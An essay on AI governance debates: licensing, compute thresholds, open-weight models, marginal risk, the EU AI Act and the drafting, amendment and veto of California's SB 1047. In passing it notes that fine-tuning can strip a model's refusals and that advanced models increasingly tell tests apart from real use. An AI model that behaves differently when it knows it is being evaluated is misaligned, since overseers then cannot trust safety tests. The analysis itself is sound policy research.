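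The prediction about time looks about right, though. If costs kept falling as they did for image classifiers, a $100 million model would cost $1 million after eight or nine years. At the faster rate that the draft treaty cites for language models, the same drop would take a little over four years. The Frontier AI Regulation paper had conceded that controls on developers might not work forever, so the two sides largely agreed about the delay but disagreed about its value. A four-year delay would help a lot if governments used it to secure DNA synthesis and stockpile vaccines, but would help little otherwise.

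Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing would worsen five risks. If thousands of applications depend on one company's model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, anyone it wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. A few developers would decide what chatbots may say, and could influence opinion on a huge scale. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who had never seen the most advanced systems.

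These harms are real, but they come mostly from having few suppliers, which can happen without licensing. They are also very different from the catastrophes that licences were supposed to prevent. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is fairly likely would accept a good deal of unfairness in hiring software to avoid one, and could try to reduce that unfairness separately.

Supporters of licensing often compared it with the approval of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, concluded that a simple version of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define because developers keep adjusting a model and connecting it to new tools after approval, whereas a pill stays the same. Drug regulators can also estimate risks from trials, while for frontier AI nobody knows the relevant probabilities.

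Microsoft supported licences and acknowledged the problem of defining which models would need them. Its policy blueprint, quoted in Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), would have exempted the existing "rich ecosystem of AI models" and covered only a small number of very advanced ones. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Axios there was a way to make compliance possible for smaller companies, but didn't describe it.

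### Compute as a measure of risk

Some of those objections would matter less if a law could precisely identify the few dangerous models. Most proposals relied on training compute to identify them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Sara Hooker, who headed the language model company Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, at the time, argued that compute was a poor choice. Biden's executive order then used 10²⁶ FLOP as its main threshold, and the EU's AI Act used 10²⁵ FLOP. Hooker could find no scientific justification in either policy for its threshold.

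Her first objection was that compute doesn't track ability closely enough. The best average score among models with under 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a later and larger relative of the model that Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed, with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Better data, new training methods and learning from the outputs of stronger models had helped small models catch up.

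Comparing Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B by parameter count overstates the gap in their training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the smaller model used roughly a fifth of the larger one's training compute. A fivefold reduction is still a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold.

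Hooker also pointed out that a training threshold ignores improvements made after the main training run, such as having a model generate many answers and keep the best. She cited research suggesting that some of these techniques improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Two models with the same FLOP count get the same treatment even if the developer of one has trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

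A developer could avoid the executive order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the total. At least one biological model had already exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, yet Hooker did not consider it clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. The policies also did not explain how to count a system built from several models or a model trained in stages by different developers.

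Finally, Hooker doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear in a model of a given size, so she questioned whether legislators could set the threshold correctly. The Frontier AI Regulation paper had used the same uncertainty to argue for early oversight.

She still supported regulating models, but with a threshold that moved each year to cover the top 5 to 10 per cent, ranked on an index that combined compute with tests of the risks a government cared about. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and rises as people get richer.

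In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford replied that Hooker had identified relevant problems but misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but thought it should be used as a first filter to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards are necessary. They thought the American and European rules already worked largely in this way.

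Developers can estimate compute before training, which gives it an advantage over Hooker's index as a first filter. A company planning a training run can't know whether its model will rank in that year's top 5 per cent, because that depends partly on its competitors. A percentage threshold would also catch some models every year, even if all of them were harmless.

Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the compute used in the main training run. Fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent to the total, and many downstream developers repeat it on the same model. Excluding it keeps the rule simple but leaves Hooker's point about later improvements largely unanswered. Heim and Koessler also suggested that regulators update the threshold as the technology changed, since cheaper training might justify lowering it and evidence that models above it were harmless would justify raising it.

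Both papers have held up fairly well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, so a fixed threshold will soon cover many more developers than intended. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed three reasons thresholds were becoming less useful, all of which appear in Hooker's essay: compute used while a model is running, learning from other models' outputs, and cheap fine-tuning.

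A law can account for some of Hooker's criticisms. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a company that trains a large model and then uses it to teach a smaller one that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. This workaround may fail under the AI Act, which also lets regulators classify a model by its performance on benchmarks. Hooker's criticisms are strong objections to a law in which compute alone determines a developer's obligations, but much weaker objections to one that uses compute to decide which developers to question first.

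### Openness, safety research and security

A broader group of critics argued that open models made AI safer. In October 2023, as the British government prepared for its AI Safety Summit, the Mozilla Foundation, which is behind the Firefox browser, hosted an open letter called the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It eventually had 1,821 signatures. Among the signatories, Yann LeCun of Meta and three people from Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, had an obvious commercial interest. Others had no such interest, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies the auditing of AI systems.

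The signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm. They wanted investment in independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new companies. They warned against hurrying into "the wrong kind" of regulation, but did not name a bill or reject regulation in general. They also admitted that they disagreed about how to manage and release open models.

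As with the extinction statement in May, the letter's breadth helped to attract signatures but leaves unclear which policies the signatories supported. Someone could sign it and still favour withholding a model that could design a pandemic virus. The letter's sharpest sentence rejects the claim that proprietary control is the only path to safety, which hardly anyone had defended in writing.

The security argument relies on an analogy with open-source software. Many programmers examine the Linux operating system and repair its flaws, and security experts distrust systems that are safe only as long as nobody looks inside. The argument is weaker for models in two respects. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read a model's 70 billion weights in the same way, so access to them allows experiments without making flaws visible. Linux users also want updates that fix flaws, whereas somebody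 using a model to write malware will keep the old version.

The argument that open models help research is better. Besides security work like that of Zou's team, Kapoor and colleagues listed interpretability (finding out how a model computes its answers) as a field that needs the weights. They added that a closed model's filters can block legitimate experiments, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic remarks. Dawn Song, one of the paper's 25 authors, had signed the extinction statement, so this view was not confined to people who dismissed catastrophic risk.

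Pythia, for example, is a set of 16 language models from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that began as a volunteer project. EleutherAI trained every model on the same data in the same order and released 154 snapshots of each one taken during training. Researchers can therefore trace when a model memorises a passage or acquires a bias, and whether larger models do so sooner. No company sells that kind of access to its commercial systems.

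Howard also noted that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had justified building powerful models partly by saying that nobody could study safety properly without them. If that is true, he argued, a professor who works on safety needs them too.

A supporter of licences could answer that most of this research uses models far below any proposed threshold, and that these models would remain available. Pythia's largest model, for example, has 12 billion parameters. For the most capable systems, developers could give approved researchers special access without publishing the weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues looked for such alternatives that would serve the aims of open source in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). But some behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, and a company that controls access can refuse it to critics. Open weights help people who want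 to make models more capable as much as they help safety researchers, so the net effect on safety is hard to estimate.

### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over open weights depends on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the extra danger that open models create beyond that of closed models and existing technology, including web search. The Frontier AI Regulation paper had accepted a similar test for dangerous capabilities, so both sides had reason to agree on the principle.

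In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a framework with six steps, and applied it to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Free automated tools already find flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping were in use already |
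| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known successful misuse of open models | Fine-tuned models depict specific people, and beginners can use them |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the software runs on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

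"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) judged that open models added little risk beyond existing technology when used to find software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make non-consensual intimate images. It argued that it was too late to control the general-purpose models that could make these images, but still feasible to act against versions tailored for abuse and against distribution of the images.

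They also reviewed seven earlier studies covering scams, disinformation, biological weapons and other misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. A study might, for instance, show that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check what a search engine would have provided. Two studies that made the comparison found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.

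The framework was the opponents' most useful contribution because it replaced a dispute about attitudes with questions that people could answer. In March 2024, Mozilla and others urged the US Department of Commerce to use the same standard in a policy review of open models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that incomplete studies don't show that the danger is small. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control, and noted that the framework can't account for risks nobody has thought of. Both kinds of risk were among the main concerns of the people they were arguing with.

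Researchers who supported licences wanted developers to show that a model was safe enough to release, but in practice a marginal-risk standard often leaves critics to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is poor, as it was for most kinds of misuse, a model would be held back under the first rule and released under the second.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. If developers compare each new open model with what is already available, every release can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. Comparing open models with closed ones can mislead too, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but not an open one.

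More recent work has done little to settle the matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that marginal risk is the right idea, but finds that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed systems. It uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China released in January 2025, to show why a single comparison on the day of release isn't enough. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get round the model's refusals, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals further. Testing has also become harder because advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

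That last problem makes marginal risk harder to measure and a licence based on pre-release tests less reliable. The 2026 framework recommends matching the scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed systems. An open release that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring.

The reassuring findings from early 2024 describe the models of that period. The finding about software flaws also depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open models have become much more capable since then, so the analysis should be repeated before the findings are applied to a 2026 model. There is no good evidence that open weights have caused the kind of mass-casualty attack that safety advocates feared, but the harm from fake intimate images was already well documented in 2024.

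### The letters on the EU AI Act

The clearest evidence of what open-source groups wanted comes from Europe, where they had a draft law to amend. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act added duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt for many purposes. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) explained that neither the European Commission's original proposal nor the member states' position had treated open-source AI as a separate category.

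LAION, a non-profit that publishes large datasets and open models, wrote to the Parliament that spring. Its supporters included Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter, Bernhard Schölkopf and more than a dozen other professors, many of them from German universities. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* they welcomed the EU's commitment to regulation and wrote that "we champion AI oversight". They made three requests:

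- Open-source researchers should be able to comply with reasonable effort, with exemptions where a rule was really meant for closed services.
- Duties should be proportionate to a model's actual risk.
- The EU should build public supercomputers for AI research, where scientists could test the highest-risk systems under strong security controls.

The last request would have suited many safety advocates, who included a public computing cluster in SB 1047 the following year.

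A second memo from the organisation, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, went further and recommended that lawmakers favour open models over closed ones and regulate applications rather than the underlying algorithms. LeCun and the board of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories, signed it. The memo's position is close to Howard's and hard to reconcile with licences for developers, but it still assumes that governments will regulate how people use AI.

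On 26 July 2023 LAION joined EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future in a more detailed paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Hugging Face and GitHub are companies that host other people's models and code, so they had business reasons to care. The six organisations wrote that AI "requires regulation", including standards, oversight and clear liability for harm. They asked for five changes:

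- The Act should define AI components clearly.
- Working together on open-source components, or posting them in a public repository, should not by itself make a developer subject to the Act.
- The new AI Office should work with open-source developers.
- The exemption for research should permit limited testing in real conditions.
- Requirements for foundation models should be proportionate, and should distinguish between different uses and ways of developing them.

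Critics had good reason to think the draft EU AI Act was too broad. By their count, several hundred open models already met its definition of a foundation model, including many built by academics and volunteers for particular languages. A university group that uploads a Basque language model is not selling a product and may never learn who uses it. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat such projects as commercial products or deployed systems.

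Of these requests, a safety advocate would question the second. Most software components in a repository are harmless until somebody builds something with them. A sufficiently capable model would be dangerous as soon as it was posted, so an exemption for components could cover the kind of release that licences were supposed to prevent. The fifth request, for rules proportionate to risk, would still allow strict rules for such a model.

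The final Act partly exempts open models from the duties on general-purpose AI. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP does. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

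## What SB 1047 required and how it was amended

While the EU was finishing its AI Act, California lawmakers were working on their own compute threshold. Scott Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill, which describes what a future law should do but imposes no duties. On 7 February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which did contain duties. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored it.

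LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between the introduced text and the final one, so two people arguing about the bill could easily have been describing different versions. A complaint that was accurate in March might have been out of date by July.

### The bill as introduced

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks or to have similar general capability. Neither criterion depended on training cost. The words "in 2024" seemed to exclude large models trained later, and in April the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded an agreement to remove those words.

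The performance test accounted for improvements in training methods, but it would also have covered more developers each year. At the rate of improvement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes, within five years it would have covered models costing about $1 million, which many start-ups could afford.

A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if somebody could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The harms were:

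- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting by itself in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity.

This comparison closely resembles the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues published the same month. A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model to bring it out.

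Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after changes that other people might make. A developer that made this determination certified it to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to protect the weights against theft, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model. It also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, with tests that outsiders could repeat. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained.

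The developer then tested the finished model. The developer could still release a model that did not qualify as safe if reasonable safeguards against misuse were in place and no unreasonable risk remained. The bill did not create a licensing regime, because no official had to approve the training or the release, but the threat of a perjury charge gave developers reason to hesitate before signing.

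SB 1047 was difficult for open-weight developers because it made them partly responsible for copies of their models. The bill defined a derivative model as any copy of a model, modified or not, and placed most duties on whoever had trained the original, so someone who fine-tuned a model had very few. The original developer had to guard against misuse of derivatives as well as of its own model, and to set reasonable requirements for the people who made them. A company that had published its weights could not do this through contracts and user monitoring, as a company selling access could. A developer could openly release a model that clearly had no hazardous capability, but probably not one that did.

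The definition of full shutdown was also badly drafted. It meant stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession of "a person", which could mean only the developer or anyone at all. The duty was easy to meet under the first reading, but under the second, the developer of an open model would have needed a way to stop copies running on other people's computers.

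A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would review the certifications, issue guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also appoint a committee on open-source AI, whose tasks would include advising on incentives, such as tax credits, for open models below the threshold. The Attorney General could sue developers who broke the rules. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could order the developer to delete the weights.

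The bill's public computing cluster, CalCompute, would go ahead only if the legislature later voted money for it.

### The June amendments

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The next version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on 5 June, contained several changes that mattered for open models:

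- A covered model now had to cost more than $100 million in computing, at market prices, as well as exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The performance test disappeared.
- If somebody fine-tuned a model using more than 25 per cent of its original training compute, the result no longer counted as a derivative.
- The shutdown duty applied to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It exempted models supplied under a standard licence that anybody could accept without negotiation, as open-weight licences usually allow.
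- Developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough, and the text explained that this didn't mean certainty.

The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill but acknowledged in a letter that the recent amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quotes the letter and explains further amendments, which the legislature printed two days later.

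The committee wrote that the shutdown duty had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers, but it explained the objection by quoting the Chamber of Commerce, which found the new licence exemption hard to interpret and inadequate. The committee replaced the exemption with a simpler rule that covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. This was a real concession, because somebody who downloaded a model would keep it even if its developer had to shut down its own copies.

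The Chamber had also objected that developers had to certify a model as safe before it existed. In April the California Legislature had renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" without fixing this problem. The committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and abolished the exemption. This gave the Chamber's members more duties, because the developer of every covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

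For fine-tuned models, the committee replaced the 25 per cent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who used that much compute to fine-tune a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model. The original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning below the threshold, though the committee doubted whether that was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI suggested in its own guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one part in 65 million of the training data, but the original developer would be responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the compute threshold for a newly trained model.

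This is the best technical argument against the bill in the official documents, and it came from a committee that supported the bill. However, a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals but is unlikely to add much knowledge of virology, so a developer could still learn a lot about the risk by using cheap fine-tuning to remove the refusals and then testing the model's knowledge. The committee responded by letting the new agency revise the compute thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million test.

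Some of the June changes made the bill stricter. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This version of the bill came closest to licensing, because a release would have depended on the auditor's approval. The committee also narrowed the marginal-risk test to information that people could find elsewhere. It worried that the old wording might exempt a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have done the same harm with a knife. The change fixed that odd case but weakened one of the few parts of the bill that matched what critics of model regulation were asking for.

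*Context Fund's Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the 3 July version of the bill would make large open models hard to develop or use in California, because it required developers to prevent downstream modifications. The text required developers to guard against catastrophic misuse, not modification in general, and it placed no such duty on ordinary users. The objection still had some force for the few companies able to train a covered model.

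### The August amendments

Wiener made his last large set of changes on 15 August, as the bill went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on the campaign's website, presents one of them as further protection for open source. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure. The amendments also counted only a person's own fine-tuning towards the threshold, since someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had.

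The other August changes were less specific to open models:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. A board of nine, including one member from the open-source community and two academics, would approve regulations that another state agency wrote. Context Fund had objected to a politically controlled agency with the power to set standards by itself.
- A signed statement replaced the certification under penalty of perjury. The Chamber of Commerce had complained about criminal liability.
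- The standard became "reasonable care", the familiar test in negligence cases, instead of reasonable assurance.
- The state could collect penalties from a developer for breaking the safety rules only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had asked in July for the division to go and for limits on enforcement before any harm occurred.

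The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept largely the same requirements for developers of covered models. They had to secure the weights, write a protocol, test the model before release, report safety incidents within 72 hours, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and protect employees who reported problems. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" one of the listed harms.

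SB 1047 required anyone renting out a very large computing cluster to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, more than a thousand times the capacity of the cluster that the Center for AI Safety runs for academics.

| | Introduced, 7 February | Assembly committee, June | Passed, August |
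|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million |
| Fine-tuned copy | Always a derivative | New covered model from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | New covered model from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if over $10 million |
| Safety protocol | Required unless the developer certified the model as safe | Required for every covered model | Required for every covered model, with a redacted copy made public |
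| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only copies and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat |
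| State body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a board of five | Board of nine, no division |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology, if funded | Department of Technology, if funded | Plan from a consortium of 14, preferably for the University of California, if funded |

The change to reasonable care mattered for open weights because it determined when a developer would be responsible for what strangers did with its model. Under the final text, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A terrorist's use of a modified model would not by itself have made the developer liable. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had been careless or had released a model despite an unreasonable risk.

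### One model and two fine-tuned copies

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model, then publishes the weights. A university lab fine-tunes the model for $50,000, and another company does so for $12 million. Encode Justice told the Assembly that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million. If it cost exactly $100 million, the original developer would have used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab 5 × 10²² and the second company 1.2 × 10²⁵.

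The original developer has a covered model under both versions of the bill. Under the introduced version, it would first have to decide whether it could swear that the model could not be dangerous. If it couldn't, it would need the protocol, the shutdown capability and safeguards against misuse of any derivative, and it could face a penalty of up to about $15 million for a first violation even if nobody had been hurt.

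Under the final text, the developer would have to write the protocol, run the tests, undergo annual audits and provide a signed statement of compliance. It would also have to be able to shut down copies of the model it controlled, but not copies controlled by others. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the maximum penalty would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, or ask a court to order compliance before any harm occurred.

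The university lab would have almost no duties under the introduced text, because its model is a derivative. The original developer might have attached conditions to the model's use, and the vague definition of a shutdown left it unclear whether the lab could keep running its copy. The lab might also have had to report incidents, since the text didn't clearly limit that duty to original developers. Under the final text, the lab would have no duties as a developer, and it could keep and modify its copy even if the original company shut down its own.

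Under the introduced text, the company that spent $12 million would be in the same position as the lab, because any fine-tuned copy was a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. Under the final text, it passes the $10 million test but would become a developer only if it had also used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the assumed price, it has used less than half that amount, so it too has no duties. It would take on the full set of duties if the price of computing fell by 60 per cent, because $12 million would then buy 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

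Read literally, the final bill's duties on derivatives did not cover the cheap fine-tuning that people usually use to remove refusals. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The lab's $50,000 copy does not fit that description. The $12 million copy does, so the original developer would have to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

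This was almost certainly a drafting mistake, made after seven months of argument about fine-tuning. The June version had no cost condition in the definition of a derivative, and in August somebody seems to have added the $10 million test there as well as to the definition of a new covered model. The mistake might not have mattered much, because developers still had to explain in their protocols how they tested for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

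### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules that could keep up with the technology and were based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

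These reasons overlap a good deal with what researchers had already argued. Two months earlier, Hooker had argued against using compute as a measure of risk, and in 2023 Howard had argued for regulating high-risk uses. The demand for evidence resembles the one Kapoor and colleagues had made. But Newsom did not mention open weights, fine-tuning, academic research or the danger of leaving powerful AI to a few companies. He may have thought the amendments had dealt with those matters, or he may never have given them much weight.

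Newsom's main objection was that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. The obvious remedy is to regulate small models too, which open-source developers would probably have liked even less than SB 1047. The introduced bill would have done this to some extent, because its performance test would have covered cheaper general-purpose models as training improved. The June amendment removed that test and added the $100 million minimum, which protected small developers but left the bill more open to Newsom's objection. Wiener replied, in a post reported in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill partly for not going far enough.

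Newsom was less fair when he wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill did require a protocol from every covered developer, whatever its model was for, but the protocol concerned mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million. The bill was also more adaptable than he suggested. Its final text let a state agency update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, although only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

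Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom supported regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, accepted that the state might need to act without Congress, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". On the day of the veto, he announced that experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, would help the state develop workable rules. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two thirds of each house, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48 in August.

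## What researchers and developers said for and against SB 1047

Fei-Fei Li, whose help Newsom announced the day he vetoed the bill, had published one of the best-known attacks on it about eight weeks earlier. Most of the other letters and articles by researchers and open-source developers appeared between then and mid-September. Wiener changed the text substantially on 15 August, so people who wrote before and after that date were discussing different versions of the bill.

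### Li's claims and Marcus's reply

Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in *Fortune* on 6 August, Li (2024) wrote that the bill would do the most damage to those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants, including universities and small companies. The 3 July version of the bill was current at the time. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, answered her in an open letter.

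| Li's claim | Marcus's reply | The bill on 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", so programmers would fear losing models they had downloaded | The duty did not cover open models that had left the developer's control | Developers had to be able to shut down their own model, and derivatives only if they controlled them |
| The original developer would be liable for other people's misuse, though nobody can predict every use | Developers needed only reasonable safeguards against a few specific catastrophes | The original developer had to give reasonable assurance against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
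| Academic research would suffer, because it depends on open models and might itself cross the threshold one day | Most requirements applied only to training runs above $100 million | A covered model had to exceed both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million |

Li was wrong about the shutdown duty. Her description fitted the February text, but the Assembly committee had narrowed the duty in June.

Li's point about liability was better. The July text made the original developer partly responsible for what other people did with a model, and a developer that took poor precautions could face a penalty even if nobody was harmed. Her concern for "budding coders" was misplaced, because the bill's $100 million threshold for training runs was far above what they would spend. Marcus was right that nobody had to predict every use, but his phrase "reasonable safeguards" made the duty sound lighter than the "reasonable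 assurance" the text then required.

Wiener had understated the duty too. According to Goldman's July article, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. The bill had no similar limit on penalties until August.

Li accepted that academic models fell below the threshold but thought better public funding could take them over it. That was unlikely, since a university would have to spend more than $100 million on a single training run. She also described the threshold as either an amount of compute or a cost of $100 million, although Orrick (2024), a law firm, had explained in July that a model had to exceed both.

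Her indirect argument was stronger. If Meta decided that publishing a covered model was too risky, universities would lose access to it. Marcus's reply about the $100 million minimum doesn't address this, because the models in question cost more than that. But the loss would have come later, because Meta's largest open model in August 2024, Llama 3.1, had taken roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than half the threshold.

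Li found it most alarming that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Wiener had already told Goldman that other California bills dealt with those problems and that "you can't do everything in one bill". Marcus complained that Li offered no concrete proposal of her own for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks, and her article contains none. Li asked for more public investment in academic AI but did not mention the bill's public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would have provided such investment if the legislature had funded it.

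### Objections to the drafting

Some open-source organisations agreed with Wiener's goals and wanted him to rewrite the bill. Mozilla (2024) sent him a letter on 8 August together with EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The three organisations called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation", praised CalCompute and asked him to reconsider four things:

- "Reasonable assurance" needed a proper definition, because the text explained only that it didn't mean certainty.
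- Developers would have to specify test results good enough to show that a model, and other people's modified versions of it, would not cause a catastrophe. The organisations doubted that anyone could do this responsibly.
- The Frontier Model Division could revise the thresholds from 2027 but had no duty to raise them as models proved harmless.
- The definition of an open-source model left out releases that come with legal or technical limits on use.

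The second request was the most important for open weights, and it matched the Assembly committee's own doubts about fine-tuning. The third was weaker because the organisations left out the $100 million minimum when they predicted that start-ups and universities would soon pass the compute threshold. If a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost just over $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same run would cost about $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

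A week later Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and dropped the division. After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but still asked Newsom to look for alternatives. It singled out only one provision, the new board's power over compute thresholds. Mozilla also feared that the bill would leave AI in the hands of fewer companies, a broader objection that a few more amendments would probably not have removed. Even the conciliatory August letter had asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure".

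Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman in July that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable fit his company's earlier positions. He complained that the drafters had imagined only large companies selling products. Public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train models, he said, and scientists learn a great deal from them. This fairly describes projects like Pythia, but they cost far less than $100 million.

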